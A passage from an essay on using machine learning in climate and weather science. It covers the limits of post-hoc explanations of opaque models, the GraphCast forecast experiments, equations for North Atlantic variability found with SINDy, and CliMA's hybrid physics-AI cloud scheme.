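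Missing data could explain these failures just as well as missing physics. Stephan Rasp and colleagues reported in 2018 that their convection network failed in a climate 4 K warmer, but that a version trained on both climates worked at the temperatures in between. The extra data added no explicit description of cloud processes to the network. Kawamleh could answer that the warm-climate data came from a simulation that did contain such a description, so the network's reliability still depended on a physics-based model. That reply seems fair, but it suggests a narrower conclusion than hers. A learned scheme may be reliable in a future climate if its training data for that climate came from a model that represents the processes.

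### What a faithful explanation leaves out

Suppose a model predicts perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly. It is tempting to conclude that the explanation also describes nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not follow. They write the relation as a chain in which each arrow points to the thing that is being approximated:

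$$f \xleftarrow{\ \phi\ } h^* \xleftarrow{\ E\ } g^*$$

Here $f$ is the phenomenon, $h^*$ the trained model and $g^*$ the explanation. Reliability compares the outcomes of $f$ with the outputs of $h^*$, and faithfulness compares $h^*$ with $g^*$. Neither comparison uses information about how $f$ produces its outcomes, so even together they cannot show how it does so.

Oh and Jin support this with three cases. In the first, networks detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays partly by reading the left–right markers on the images. Attribution maps correctly showed this, but not that the markers were spurious. Researchers could recognise the fault only because they knew how radiologists work and where the images came from. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

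The second case is a spurious feature that goes with the right answer in all the data available for testing, such as the way patients are positioned for the X-ray. A network that relies on position then scores the same as one that relies on the disease. More data of the same kind cannot separate them, so someone has to create a case in which the two features predict different answers. Hydrologists have nearly the same problem with heat and sunshine. They can raise the temperatures in a network's inputs without adding sunshine, as Wi and Steinschneider did, but they still need physics to judge whether the network's output is right.

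In the third case the model is right for every possible input and uses no spurious feature, but its structure can still differ from nature's. For example, one program could sum the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ by adding them one at a time, and another by calculating $n(n+1)/2$. Both give 5,050 for $n=100$ and agree for every other $n$. A perfect explanation of the second program would describe the formula, and would be wrong about a natural process that adds the numbers one at a time.

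Even a complete account of GraphCast's internal calculations would describe the model, not necessarily the atmosphere. Building known physics into the network helps, but the modeller, not the network, then supplies that part of the structure, and how the network carries out each step within it remains an open question.

The argument is convincing that accuracy and faithfulness do not prove that a network works as nature does, but they may still make it more likely. A network that predicts well in many different climates may be more likely to have found the real relation than a shortcut. However, this is an assumption about what networks tend to learn, and no score or attribution map can establish it. The planetary network predicted orbits almost perfectly, yet its force laws were nonsensical, so the assumption should not be taken for granted.

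Oh and Jin allow that explanations can at least suggest hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work. Scientists still need outside support, such as existing theory or a possible experiment, to tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the training data. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that imperfect explanations can give scientists justified understanding.

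### New science from inspection

So far, inspecting networks has mostly revealed what scientists already knew. In 2021 Emily Gordon and colleagues trained networks to predict shifts in the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow swing in North Pacific temperatures, and examined them with LRP. The networks relied on ocean patterns that earlier work had already linked to these shifts, including a build-up of heat in the western Pacific one to two years before. The result supports that work. Studies of GraphCast's hidden states have likewise found representations of cyclones and sea ice, which meteorologists already knew about.

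In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim came closer to a new claim about the atmosphere. They used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting state of each 2020 forecast so that the forecast better matched the weather that followed. This cut ten-day errors by 86% on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. They took this as a challenge to the long-standing idea that day-to-day weather can't be usefully forecast more than about two weeks ahead.

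The result holds for GraphCast, but extending it to the atmosphere is the step Oh and Jin warn against. The two-week limit comes from the butterfly effect, which none of the learned models that Selz and Craig tested reproduced realistically. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, the largest improvement was only 21%, at four days. So much of the adjustment seems to have corrected for GraphCast's own faults, although some of it may have corrected errors in ERA5.

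### Three equations for the North Atlantic

Researchers can build a model that people can read from the start, instead of explaining a large network afterwards. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019, partly because an explanation of a black box can misrepresent how it works, and a readable model doesn't need a separate explanation.

In *Using AI-Discovered Equations to Study Climate Variability*, MacLeod describes recent work by Andrew Nicoll and colleagues at Oxford. They wanted to know how three quantities influence one another: slow swings in North Atlantic sea surface temperature, the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland, and rainfall over the North Atlantic. The pressure pattern, called the North Atlantic Oscillation, strongly influences Europe's winters.

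They used an algorithm called SINDy, short for Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics. The user gives it a list of possible terms $\theta_k$, such as each quantity, its square and its products with the others. The algorithm then looks for a short sum that reproduces how fast a quantity $x$ changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\xi_1\theta_1+\xi_2\theta_2+\dots+\xi_m\theta_m$$

The usual version fits all the coefficients $\xi_k$, sets the small ones to zero, refits the rest and repeats. For a weight on a spring, with position $q$ and velocity $p$, the first fit might give $dp/dt=-0.97q+0.02p+0.03q^2$. Dropping the two small terms and refitting might give $dp/dt=-0.99q$, which is close to the true law, $dp/dt=-q$.

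Nicoll and colleagues used monthly records from 1950 to 2022 and chose three linked equations from hundreds of candidates, balancing accuracy against simplicity. They then tested them on records from 1900 to 1939. The equations had some skill in predicting statistics of sea temperature and rainfall several years to a decade ahead. They also produced a 20-year cycle, although the algorithm was given only changes from one month to the next. The group interprets this cycle as an ocean oscillation that would slowly fade if the pressure pattern did not drive it.

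Terms with rainfall were among those that recurred most reliably across the candidate models. Rain could plausibly link ocean and atmosphere in both directions, because condensing vapour heats the air, while fresh water makes the sea less salty and can slow the currents that carry heat north. The group proposes that the pressure pattern responds differently to sea temperature when rainfall is above normal than when it is below. In an equation, such a dependence takes the form of a product. If $A$ is the sea temperature anomaly, $R$ the rainfall anomaly and $N$ the pressure index, then

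$$\frac{dN}{dt}=(b+cR)\,A+\dots$$

With invented values of $b=0.1$ and $c=0.2$, one unit of warmth would raise $N$ at a rate of 0.3 in a wet period ($R=1$) and lower it at a rate of 0.1 in a dry one ($R=-1$). A scientist can see this in the equation and look for it in other data. To get the same hypothesis from a large network, the scientist would have to find the relation and then show that the explanation was faithful to the network.

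The equations specify what the model computes, but the Atlantic may not work that way. The records from 1950 to 2022 cover fewer than four 20-year cycles, and the test period covers two. Direct measurements of rain over the open ocean were scarce before satellites, which makes the early test less reliable. An outside influence on all three quantities, such as air pollution, could also appear in the equations as a link between them. Hannah Christensen, a member of the group, says that the tools are revealing new scientific knowledge and that the group will spend the coming months checking the ideas against observations. For now, the feedbacks are hypotheses, though more specific ones than most attribution maps have produced.

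The method also works best for small problems. Three equations can summarise the slow behaviour of an ocean basin, but they can't forecast tomorrow's weather. Clouds are an intermediate case. In 2024 Arthur Grundner and colleagues found an equation with 11 adjustable constants that predicts the cloud cover in a grid box with an R² of 0.94, comparable to neural networks. After some adjustment, it also transferred to ERA5 better than the other schemes they tested. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, report that a readable scheme of this type reduced errors in an atmospheric simulation. For the ocean, *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) describes options ranging from known formulas with fitted constants to learned equations and neural networks, and many of its hybrid simulations showed promising improvements.

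### Neural networks as links in a chain

Schneider's September 2026 essay explains the reasoning behind CliMA's use of AI. It was prompted by OpenAI's announcement of an apparent proof about the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes fluid flow. Software had verified the proof, but mathematicians were still trying to understand it. Schneider argues that understanding is valuable in itself in both mathematics and science, and that people also need it to trust climate predictions. His group therefore keeps the physical equations and uses AI for the parts that theory leaves uncertain. Schneider, Leung and Wills (2024) had already proposed this combination for turbulence and clouds.

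The group's scheme for rising air shows how it works. As a plume rises, it mixes with the drier air around it, and its humidity $q_u$ changes with height as

$$\frac{dq_u}{dz}=-\varepsilon\,(q_u-q_e)$$

where $q_e$ is the humidity of the surroundings and $\varepsilon$ is the mixing rate. With 16 grams of water per kilogram in the plume, 10 outside and a mixing rate of 0.2 per kilometre, the plume loses 1.2 grams per kilogram for each kilometre it rises, before any rain forms. Physics gives the form of this equation, but theory does not determine $\varepsilon$ well. In 2024 Costa Christopoulos and colleagues, including Schneider, let a neural network estimate it from local conditions. They ran the whole column model during training and compared the results with detailed cloud simulations, so the network learned while connected to the equations around it. A wrong estimate would make the plume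 too moist or too dry, but the mixing itself could not create water.

Schneider (2026), in *Hybrid Physics/AI Model of Turbulence, Convection, & Cloud Feedback in CliMA Model*, describes a further step, in which the group calibrates the climate model directly with observations to narrow its projections. This ties the uncertain links more closely to the real atmosphere. But because the group adjusts the mixing rate $\varepsilon$ to make the whole model match the data, a wrong rate could again compensate for an error elsewhere in the model, and the match could fail in a warmer climate. A scientist can plot $\varepsilon$ for each kind of cloud and compare it with estimates from detailed simulations of that warmer climate, which is an advantage over a fully learned model.
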